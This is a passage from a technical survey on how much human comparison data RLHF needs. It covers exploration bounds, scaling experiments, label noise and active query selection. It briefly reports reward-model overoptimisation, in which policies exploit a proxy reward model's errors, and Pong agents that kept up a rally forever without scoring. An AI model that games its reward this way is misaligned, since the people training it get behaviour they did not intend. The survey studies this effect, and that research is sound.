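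The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one, and a best policy with limited KL divergence from the starting model. It also assumes that the probability of each preference is a weighted sum of d known features of the two responses. Even when the reward is linear in its features, the logistic curve makes these probabilities nonlinear in them, so d may be much larger than the number of weights in the reward. An appendix replaces d with a general complexity measure, which, like PbOP's eluder dimension for preferences, may depend on how flat the link function is.

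Chen and colleagues tested the opponent's role by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with labels from a reward model instead of people. In one version, both responses came from the current model, and in the other, one came from the original model. After the third round, the first version beat the original model 91% of the time and the second 89%. According to the text, the second version's rewards hardly changed between the last two rounds, but the table of average rewards shows the opposite, possibly because two entries are swapped. The full algorithm had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for the same training without deliberate exploration. This small difference is weak evidence for the theory, particularly because the tested version leaves out part of the exploration bonus.

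### Why both responses should improve

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that two earlier ways of choosing comparisons can fail for an exponentially long time, so the exponential factors are not just a result of loose proofs. Li and Yan consider a finite list of responses to one prompt, with the reward reduced by β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

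One of these approaches, used by the algorithm VPO, draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose response A has reward 1 and responses B and C have reward 0. If an optimistic learner happens not to try A at the start, it remains uncertain how B and C compare with A. It therefore expects that B and C may be much better, and keeps choosing them. Comparing B with C gives it no information about A. With a probability of at least 16%, its shortfall stays at 1/2 or more for about e^(R/β)/2 rounds. If the assumed reward range R is ten times β, that is about 11,000 rounds. The delay occurs because the learner doesn't compare A with B, rather than because the link is flat, since a single comparison between them would be informative.

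The other approach compares a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. Suppose the starting model nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and two rare responses have rewards R and R − 2. Both beat the common response almost every time, so comparing them with it doesn't reveal which is better. If R is 10 and the starting model gives each rare response once in 20,000 tries, the proof shows that this can continue for about 11,000 rounds. However, the proof guarantees only a 1 in 64 probability of failure, with a shortfall of 0.01.

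Li and Yan's own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It also measures uncertainty relative to the current policy, so the differences it is uncertain about are also those that its comparisons test. SE-POPO keeps each opponent for a whole stage, while this algorithm changes it every round. Its regret after T rounds grows as

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

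times a polynomial in the number of responses, the reward range and log T, and factors for how well the starting model agrees with human preferences. To bring the average regret down to ε, the number of rounds must grow as ε^−(β+2). For β = 0.02, a value that Li and Yan report for InstructGPT, this is almost the usual 1/ε². For β = 1 it is 1/ε³. They conjecture that a learner can avoid the exponential factor only by accepting a slower rate of this kind.

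When β is positive, this bound also assumes that if people strongly prefer one response to another, the starting model doesn't make the preferred one too much less likely than the other. The theorem also treats each response separately, which is a bigger limitation for large action spaces. Even with β = 0, the number of rounds can grow as fast as the fourth power of the number of responses, and a language model has far too many possible responses for such a bound to be useful. The theorem doesn't include prompts either.

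Both papers avoid the exponential factor by letting the learner compare good responses with other good responses. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) analyses the same idea through the slope of the link function near the best response. When both responses are close to the best, their difference is close to zero, where the link function is steepest. The main term in the regret bound grows as √T and depends only on this local slope. The inverse of the smallest slope appears only in a term that matters less as T grows. Wang and colleagues had conjectured that a local measure of the slope could reduce the exponential dependence in their bounds.

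The remaining term can still be the larger one at ordinary accuracies. Leaving out the other factors, the main term's contribution to average regret falls to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. With an inverse slope of 22,000, the remaining term's contribution takes 2.2 million rounds to fall that far. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) traces the use of local slopes to 2020 work on logistic bandits, in which a learner chooses single options and receives yes-or-no feedback. Not all new bounds use local slopes. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) requires the learner to do well relative to a baseline, and the main term of its regret bound still contains the inverse of the smallest slope.

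### Asking about one move at a time

A robot that slips can't always choose its outcomes, but its owner can compare smaller pieces of behaviour. Zhan and colleagues analyse a version of REGIME in which she compares two possible actions in a single state. They assume that she judges each action by its *advantage*, which is the total reward of taking that action and then behaving optimally, minus the total reward of behaving optimally from the start. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other action.

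The constant in the bound then depends on the largest loss from a single wrong action, instead of the range of total reward. On the robot's grid, if moves never fail and the robot can always reverse them, a wrong move wastes at most two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. The loss is at most 2, however long the episode, and the inverse slope is at most about 9.5, compared with 485 million for whole trajectories of twenty steps. If one cell contains a staircase that the robot can descend but can't climb, a wrong move could lose the reward of fifteen steps, and the inverse slope rises to about 3.3 million.

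The algorithm asks separate questions about each of the H steps. If the limits on features and weights are fixed, the total number of questions grows as

$$\frac{H^{3}d^{2}\kappa_{\text{adv}}^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

where κ_adv is the inverse slope at the largest loss. The fitted advantages give the policy directly: in each state, the robot takes the action with the highest one.

These questions are shorter but harder for the owner to answer. To compare two moves, she has to know how well an ideal robot could do after each. A move onto the carpet may look bad but lead to the charger sooner, so she would answer wrongly if she judged only the move itself or imagined how the actual, half-trained robot would continue. Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their bound for single moves by assuming that the owner compares only immediate rewards. Their algorithm then has to work out the long-term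 consequences by exploring.

Zhan and colleagues' method also makes a stronger assumption, that the advantage, rather than the reward, is a weighted sum of d known features. The advantage depends on where each move leads, so a reward with ten weights can produce advantages that need hundreds. In a table, d is again the number of states times the number of actions. The owner's answers also apply only to the environment she had in mind. If someone later closes a door, the best move may change in many cells even though her preferences haven't, and she may have to answer the questions about those cells again.

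## How does performance grow with the amount of feedback in practice?

In published experiments, simulated robots learn to walk or run from several hundred comparisons. Reward models for language still improve after tens or hundreds of thousands, though each further comparison adds less. The bounds can't provide such numbers, but the experiments are also limited, because in most of them a program made the comparisons instead of a person.

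### History: robots and video games, 2017 to 2021

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons per task. People saw two 1.5-second clips (15 to 60 time steps each, depending on the robot) and took three to five seconds to answer, so each task required less than an hour of human time. They also trained agents on the same tasks with 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher programmed reward. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained directly on the programmed reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the reward fitted to the answers also favours behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

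The rewards in these tasks are all quadratic functions of the robot's measurements, so they have fewer unknowns than a judgement about a piece of text. The clips are also short, which reduces the extra feedback needed to learn from comparisons of long trajectories.

Seven Atari video games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The agents improved on most games and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but on Q*bert the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. (The paper's counts of simulated labels for Atari are inconsistent. One sentence gives 350, 700 and 1,400, as for the robots, but the results refer to 3,300.)

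*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives scores at two amounts of feedback for both the A3C method of Christiano and colleagues and a newer method that uses DQN, which learns the long-run value of each action.

| Game | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
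| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

Doubling the labels raised the DQN agent's score in three games and lowered it in two. In Enduro, the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the number of labels. The A3C agent rarely passed another car by chance, so a judge who rewarded only successful passes had almost nothing to reward. Human judges rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent learned the game from their answers.

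Christiano and colleagues also used simulated labels to test their method with parts removed one at a time. Three of these tests concern the number of questions.

- *Clip length.* On the robotics tasks, single frames gave much worse results than clips for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips conveyed more per question but less per frame. The paper therefore recommends the shortest clip at which the judge's time goes into watching rather than into working out the situation.
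- *Choice of questions.* The standard version fitted three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and asked about those on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than asking about random pairs.
- *Timing.* When all the questions came at the start of training, the fitted reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

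The poor result for early questions fits the theory of coverage, since clips from an untrained agent don't represent what a trained one does.

To reduce the number of questions, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had their agent practise reaching as many different states as possible before the first one, so that the first clips showed varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changed, the algorithm also recalculated the rewards of all past experience and learned from it again. On three locomotion tasks with 1,400 simulated answers, the agent matched a reference agent trained on the programmed reward. With the same number of answers, a modernised version of the 2017 method fell short of its own reference agent.

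With human answers, given by the authors, 50 comparisons were enough to teach a one-legged robot a backflip. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for the same task. Neither paper measures the quality of the flips, so the factor of 18 is only a rough indication of how much less feedback was needed. Asking about uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged robot, but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah.

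A direct test of the theory would enlarge an environment while keeping the task the same, and neither paper does this. The four-legged robot has more joints than the Walker, but its reward and dynamics are also different. Any of these differences could explain why choosing questions helps more there.

### History: summaries and a threshold at 2,000 comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early study with language models, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which took thousands of hours of paid work. To test how much the number of comparisons mattered, they trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of them.

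Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, which would add about 3.3 points. At that rate, a gain of ten points would take around 500 times as much data, but the trend can't continue that far because people disagree about the answers. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data already came close to the accuracy of a single human judge.

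For a reward with a fixed number of unknowns, the bounds predict that the error in reward differences falls by 29% with each doubling of the feedback, so the gains in accuracy should shrink as the error approaches zero. A steady gain over three doublings is consistent with this, but it isn't evidence that the reward models had nearly learned the reward.

A small gain in accuracy can still matter, because the policy searches for responses that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a simulated judge. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, replaced human judges and always labeled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. Smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90,000 of these labels. The experiment then selected responses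 by their proxy scores and recorded their gold scores.

One way to select is *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The gold score rises at first, peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and then falls as the selection increasingly favours the proxy's mistakes. More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced this overoptimisation, although α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy.

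Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and using them to select outputs hardly improved the gold score. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Repeating the same comparisons four times during training made no difference, but collecting four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, so the small datasets lacked information rather than training steps. Larger proxies didn't cross the threshold much earlier, though Gao and colleagues mention that this finding contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up. The robots' success with a few hundred comparisons shows that 2,000 isn't a general minimum.

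### Do the returns run out?

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining, the initial training of a language model on large amounts of text. They trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, code and general chat. The weak returns concern quantities other than the amount of human feedback, so they are not evidence that more feedback soon stops helping.

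RLHF can use more prompts, or more responses per prompt, without new human feedback, because a finished reward model scores the responses. When the policy was trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the score from the reward model kept rising, while performance on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five tests was 50.7 before RLHF, 52.3 with 4 responses per prompt, and 53.0 with 16.

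Larger policies also gained less from a fixed reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model may be limiting the policies' gains, in which case better feedback could help even when more training doesn't.

The reward model did improve when they increased its own data. Using 11,000 mathematics questions, they varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40 and the share of questions used from an eighth to all. Increasing either one helped the reward model pick the best of 64 solutions. For the same total number of solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions per question, and the gain from adding questions was nearly linear over the range they tested. This agrees with the role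 of coverage in the theory, since another solution to the same question tests fewer new directions than a new question does. However, the labels marked solutions as right or wrong, and comparisons of taste or helpfulness may behave differently.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the proportion of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts. The new data also consisted of prompts for training the policy, so the result isn't evidence about the value of more comparisons.

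The quality of comparisons may matter as much as their quantity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million remained after curation. People checked quality in a first stage, and language models guided by those human judgements curated the rest, so people gave fewer than 40 million answers. The reward models trained on the curated data had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best existing 70-billion-parameter model on average over seven tests.

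The curated collection also gave better results than any existing mixture of preference data. This supports careful curation, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the new collection also differed from the older ones in size and origin. The collection also shows that the number of preference pairs can be a misleading measure of human effort, because a small number of human judgements can guide a very large number of machine judgements.

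### A ceiling that grows with the square root of a logarithm

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. It gives the most that any policy can gain over the starting model after M comparisons, if its KL divergence from that model is at most K:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

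Their model treats the possible responses as a long list and draws each one's reward independently from the same bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The gain Δ is the average reward of the chosen response minus μ. The starting model earns μ on average because it chooses without knowing the rewards. Whoever picks the pairs for comparison doesn't know the rewards either.

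The proof treats the two limits separately. The limit from K comes from a general inequality about how far an average can rise when a probability distribution changes. For bell-shaped rewards, it gives, for every positive number t,

$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits performance because M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The answers give no information about any other response, so its expected reward remains μ. Even with the exact reward of every compared response, a policy could do no better than choose the best suitable one. The highest of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and a slightly more careful version of this argument replaces N with 1 + 2pM.

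If p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter, the ceiling with 1,000 comparisons is σ√15.2, or 3.9σ, because log(2,001) is 7.6. With a million comparisons it is 5.4σ, so a thousand times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by 38%.

| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | KL divergence needed to reach it | n in best-of-n with that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 | 5,400 |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 | 54,000 |
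| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 | 540,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 | 5.4 million |

Performance grows slowly because exceptional responses are rare. Raising the ceiling from 4σ to 5σ takes about 90 times as many comparisons, and from 5σ to 6σ about 245 times as many. The two limits also suggest keeping the policy's divergence near log(pM), since a much lower divergence wastes some of the feedback, and a higher one gives the policy room to exploit the reward model's errors without raising the ceiling.

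Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of this ceiling. Their policy compares every pair among √(2M) responses, so 1,000 comparisons are enough for 44 responses, which form 946 pairs. If the judge never errs, these comparisons give the complete ranking. If she follows the Bradley–Terry model, the share of comparisons each response wins gives a good approximation of the ranking once M is large. Using √(2M) responses instead of 2M roughly halves the logarithm, so for large M and K the gain is lower than the ceiling by a factor of about √2.

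The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent across responses, which makes each response a separate unknown, as in the earlier example with one good response in a million. If the reward were linear in ten known features, a few thousand answers could be enough to score any response, and only K would limit the gain. The theorem therefore describes a learner that can't generalise, and p is a rough proxy for any generalisation that does occur.

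### The test with 300,000 simulated comparisons

The experiment that accompanies the theorem used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection and used a smaller language model to generate 600 responses to each. They arranged these into 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They made the smaller datasets by using fewer prompts, down to two prompts with 600 pairs.

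They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For every dataset size, they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score at any n. They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks, with ten trained models per curve. For best-of-n with the smallest proxy, the table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve explains.

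| Growth with M | Labels without noise | Bradley–Terry labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The fit of 97 to 99% reported in the paper's summary is for labels without noise, across all three proxy sizes. With noisy labels, the fit is 94.7 to 96.3%. Replacing best-of-n with a method that weights each response by its proxy score hardly changed the results.

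These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M over this range. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is much weaker, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons once a and b are fitted. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant in any of the four tests, and the plain logarithm fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The square root of the logarithm fitted better for larger proxies trained without noise.

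The good fit also doesn't confirm the theorem's explanation. All the test prompts and responses were new, so the reward model had no human feedback on any response it scored. According to the theorem, it should have gained nothing. Its gains must come from generalisation, which the independence assumption excludes. The formula may still usefully summarise how that generalisation improves, but the theorem doesn't show why it should take this form.

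Because each larger dataset also had more prompts, the experiment measures the combined effect of more comparisons and more variety. The results of Hou and colleagues suggest that the curve would probably be flatter if all the extra comparisons concerned the same prompts. Only two or three of the ten models had 2,000 comparisons or fewer, which is too few models to check the threshold that Gao and colleagues found. Choosing the best n by the gold score gives each proxy an advantage that a developer without a gold model wouldn't have.

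The reward distributions for the four prompts examined weren't exactly bell-shaped either, with longer tails on the low side. This affects extrapolation because the ceiling depends on how often exceptionally good responses occur. If a prompt has a single correct answer, for instance, the gain stops growing once the policy finds it. Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves can also change the curve.

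### What simulated labels leave out

In most of these experiments, the judge was a program that never made a mistake. People do, and random mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed. If a judge gives the wrong answer with probability q on every pair, the margin of right over wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2q. As a rule of thumb, the learner then needs

$$\frac{1}{(1-2q)^2}$$

times as many comparisons. That is 1.2 times as many for a mistake rate of 5%, 1.6 for 10% and 4 for 25%.

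The Atari results are consistent with this rule. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports mistake rates between 5 and 10%, which had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones, so matching one simulated label took about 1.7 human labels. Random mistakes could account for most of that gap. They also suspected that it came partly from differences between people labelling the same run, and from periods of rapid labelling that produced too many questions about similar behaviour.

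Summaries have no programmed reward to check judgments against, but agreement between judges gives a rough estimate of the factor above. If two judges make independent mistakes at the same rate, the factor equals 1/(2a − 1), where a is how often they agree. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed 73% of the time, which gives a factor of about 2.2. This would be the increase over a judge who never errs, such as the gold model of Gao and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones in 33.6% of cases, an error rate that gives a factor of about 9.

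People make more mistakes when the two clips they are comparing look alike. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates judges who err this way and finds that existing methods for filtering out bad labels have more trouble with these errors than with errors that are equally likely on every pair. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmark tasks, doesn't assume that the algorithm knows how irrational or biased its simulated judge is.

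People can also disagree with a program because they are judging by different criteria. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared human and scripted labels on the same pairs and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In a maze, for example, people noticed whether the robot was heading in the right direction, which the program did not account for. Human labels can therefore be more useful than simulated ones. When Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright, the version trained on human labels clearly outperformed the one trained on simulated labels.

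Tests with scripted judges may also rank methods wrongly. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compared three methods using both scripted and human labels. Two performed similarly with either, but the third did much worse with scripted labels.

Human labels disagreed most often with the programmed reward in two datasets where a simulated hand manipulates a pen. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% of the labels in one and 55% in the other contradicted the reward. The paper treats these contradictions as noise and identifies them as the main limit on its method's performance there. As support, it reports that when random errors were added to the labels for a four-legged robot, all the methods tested got worse as the error rate approached 50%.

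A judge who tossed a coin would contradict the programmed reward only half the time. If the 60% contradiction rate isn't due to chance, people were following a consistent preference that partly opposes that reward, and more of their answers would take the agent further from a high score. We can't tell from the score whether such an agent has failed to learn or has learned what the people wanted.

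## When does choosing the comparisons provably reduce their number?

In *active querying*, the learner picks each comparison based on what is still uncertain, while in *passive querying* it draws comparisons from a fixed distribution. Active querying saves the most comparisons when random ones would rarely test something that matters. If random pairs already test everything about equally often, it saves only a constant factor, because noise in the answers determines how fast the error shrinks.

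### Binary search and the limit set by noise

Suppose the robot's owner would accept a detour to keep it off her carpet, up to some limit between 0 and 10 metres. In each question, she chooses between the carpet route and a detour. If she never makes a mistake, binary search narrows her limit down to an interval of about 1 cm in ten questions. The first detour is 5 metres, the second is 2.5 or 7.5 metres depending on her answer, and each later question again halves the remaining range. With detours of random length, it takes about 2,000 questions before the nearest detours on either side of her limit are typically 1 cm apart. If ε is the permitted error as a fraction of the range, binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) questions, while the number of random questions needed grows as 1/ε.

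Now suppose that she follows the Bradley–Terry model, that each metre of detour lowers the reward by 1, and that her limit is 5 metres. When a detour is close to the limit, the two routes are almost equally good and her answer is nearly a coin toss. Questions about such detours are still the most informative, because the logistic curve is steepest there, with a slope of 1/4. After n of these questions, the standard error is 2/√n metres, so reducing it to 1 cm takes 40,000 answers even if every question is the best possible one. Random detours take about 101,000 answers, since the slope averages only about 0.1 over the range. Choosing the questions therefore reduces the number of answers by a factor of 2.5, and both numbers quadruple if the permitted error halves.

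The saving grows with the range of rewards. If the detours went up to 100 metres, most random questions would have an obvious answer, and choosing the questions would reduce their number by a factor of about 25. But once a search has narrowed the limit to a metre or so, estimating it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² questions, whichever ones the learner asks. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a similar lower bound for regret. In the worst case, keeping regret to the order of √T over T rounds takes a number of questions proportional to T.

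### Asking about the most uncertain pair

When the reward is linear in d known features, the learner can calculate how uncertain each pair is before asking about it. If x_i is the feature difference in question i, define

$$V_n = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top} \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_n(x)=\sqrt{x^{\top}V_n^{-1}x}$$

V_n is the identity matrix I plus n times the data covariance that defined the error norm for fixed data. Ignoring the link function, the error in the predicted reward difference of a pair x is at most about √d · u_n(x). A rule from *optimal design*, a branch of statistics, is to ask about the pair with the largest u_n.

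To see why this works, assume that feature differences have length at most 1. As in the bound on the eluder dimension of a linear reward, each question multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + u², where u is the uncertainty of that pair just before the question. The determinant is also the product of d eigenvalues, which add up to at most d + n, and such a product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Therefore

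$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+u_{i-1}(x_i)^2\big)\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac{n}{d}\Big)^{d}$$

Since u is at most 1, log(1 + u²) is at least 0.69u². Taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{i-1}(x_i)^2\;\le\;1.44\,d\,\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{d}\Big)$$

This is the *elliptical-potential argument*. With ten features, the total is at most 67 after 1,000 questions and at most 100 after 10,000, so most of the later questions must be about pairs with little uncertainty left.

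The inequality holds for any sequence of questions, including random ones. But if the learner always asks about the most uncertain pair, every other pair is at most as uncertain at the time, and further answers can only reduce u. After n questions, the squared uncertainty of every pair is therefore at most the average for the pairs asked about, which is the sum above divided by n. With ten features, u is at most 0.26 for every pair after 1,000 questions and 0.10 after 10,000. Including the factor √d, the number of comparisons needed to bring every predicted reward difference within ε of its true value grows as d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With random questions, the average can be just as small even if the learner has hardly asked about some rare kind of pair.

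### When one feature rarely varies

Suppose again that 99% of the available pairs of routes differ by one unit of distance and 1% by one unit of carpet time. The table gives the standard errors of the two weights after 1,000 questions, assuming that the routes in each pair are almost equally good.

| Questions | About distance | About carpet | Error, distance | Error, carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
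| Random | 990 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Split evenly | 500 | 500 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

An even split gives the carpet weight fifty times as many informative answers as random sampling does, so random sampling would need 50,000 questions to estimate it as accurately. More generally, if each pair differs in only one of d features, and the rarest feature differs in a share p of randomly sampled pairs, an even split gives that feature 1/(dp) times as many answers. When all features are equally common, this factor is 1, and choosing the comparisons does not reduce the number needed.

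Whether the extra accuracy is useful depends on which route is best. With the two routes from the earlier example, an even split divides the bound for fixed data by 50 if the carpet route B is best, but doubles it if route A is best, because half the questions are then about an irrelevant feature. Finding 500 different carpet pairs also takes a pool of about 50,000 pairs, unless the owner answers some questions more than once.

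### A prompt that random sampling misses

Developers of language models can choose both the prompts and the responses that people compare, but they usually draw the prompts at random. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) that random drawing can fail. Their example has N prompts with two responses each, and a reward with two features. The feature difference between the responses is (1, 0) for all but one of the prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for the remaining one. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 for every prompt.

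A learner that asks about T random prompts, with T much smaller than N, will probably never ask about the unusual one. If all the answers favour the first response, the best-fitting weights of length at most α are (α, 0). These weights give the right choice for the ordinary prompts, but for the unusual prompt they wrongly favour the second response by α/2. With α = 2 log(N − 1), the judge makes mistakes so rarely that the learner learns these weights with a probability of at least 1 − 2T/N. For 100,000 prompts and 1,000 questions, this probability is at least 98%, and the response chosen for the unusual prompt is worse by 11.5.

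An active learner avoids the problem almost immediately. After a question about one kind of prompt, the other kind is more uncertain, so the learner asks about that kind next. If both answers favour the first response, the best-fitting weights are already the true ones.

The failure is so large because Das and colleagues measure the shortfall on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 100,000 prompts, the shortfall is only about 0.0001. The example also needs rewards that grow with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the failure disappears if the learner can ask about every prompt.

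The APO algorithm finds the most uncertain pair of responses for each prompt, then selects the most uncertain of these pairs for comparison. It weights each past comparison by the slope of the logistic curve at the predicted reward difference, so a comparison with a nearly certain outcome hardly reduces the uncertainty. At the end, it averages its estimates of the reward weights from all rounds and picks the response that scores highest under that average.

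Under the Bradley–Terry model, with known features and bounded weights, the shortfall on the worst prompt falls as 1/√T after T comparisons. Reducing it to ε takes on the order of κd²/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features and κ is the largest inverse slope. Many earlier bounds contain κ² instead of κ. Das and colleagues also report that a simplified version of their method did better than random sampling with two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2B.

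### Skipping questions with predictable answers

APO needs a pool of prompts to choose from. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) consider prompts that arrive one at a time, so the learner decides only which responses to compare and whether to request a comparison. For each prompt, their algorithm draws a random baseline response and selects the response that could plausibly beat it by the most. If the reward difference between the two is uncertain enough, the algorithm requests a comparison. Otherwise, it uses the selected response without requesting one.

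The guarantee assumes that, for every prompt, any suboptimal response is worse than the best one by at least a gap Δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm then needs at most d²/Δ² comparisons and has a total regret of at most d²/Δ, however many prompts arrive.

The elliptical-potential argument explains why the questions stop. The algorithm asks only when u exceeds about Δ/√d. Below that threshold, the error in the predicted difference is smaller than the gap, so the algorithm can already identify the best response. Each question above the threshold adds at least Δ²/d to the sum of squared uncertainties, and that sum can't exceed d times a logarithm. Dividing one by the other gives d²/Δ². (The published algorithm redraws one of the responses just before asking, so the actual question may concern a less uncertain pair. This simple count ignores that step.)

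With ten features, d²/Δ² is 400 for a gap of 0.5 and a million for a gap of 0.01. A language model can give two responses that differ by one comma, so the smallest gap may be tiny. A developer could base the threshold on the permitted error ε instead, but the same argument then gives d²/ε² comparisons, the usual rate. The gap condition therefore helps only if the second-best response is clearly worse than the best.

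Ji and colleagues tested a practical version, ADPO, based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. When the model's prediction for a pair is confident, ADPO uses that prediction as the label. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on an existing collection of about 62,000 comparisons. ADPO used about half as many labels as ordinary DPO and scored 0.35 percentage points higher on a set of standard tests. The skipped labels were evidently not essential, but this comparison doesn't show whether DPO would have done equally well with a random half of the labels.

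### Choosing questions for a robot

A robot can't choose feature differences directly, because it has to find policies that produce them. REGIME finds them with a search that is computationally intractable even in tabular environments, which the randomised algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoids. In each round, their algorithm draws reward weights from a bell curve that is wide in the directions the comparisons have tested least. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy for those weights, and the owner compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. A rarely tested feature sometimes receives a large weight by chance, and the robot then seeks it out.

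The number of comparisons needed to find an ε-optimal policy grows as κd³/ε². This bound has an extra factor of d compared with APO's because exploration is random, but it contains κ only once, unlike REGIME's. The guarantee requires a learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any given reward, but it doesn't restrict how the environment works.

The version that selects pairs from batches works as follows.

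1. The robot collects pairs without asking about them until the determinant of V, calculated as if she had judged them all, has grown by a fixed factor.
2. The algorithm picks the pair that would raise the determinant the most, then the next, and may pick the same pair more than once.
3. It stops as soon as the chosen questions have raised the determinant as much as asking about every pair once would have.

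There are few batches because the determinant can't grow quickly for long. If a batch ends whenever the determinant doubles, 10,000 rounds with ten suitably scaled features produce at most about 100 batches. The owner can answer all the questions in a batch at once.

If all the pairs in a batch are equally informative, the third step does not reduce the number of comparisons, which is consistent with the worst-case lower bound. In an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated answers, the version that selected its questions reached the highest reward and needed considerably fewer comparisons than the versions without selection. These results are medians over ten runs of a simple task.

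### Near-ties

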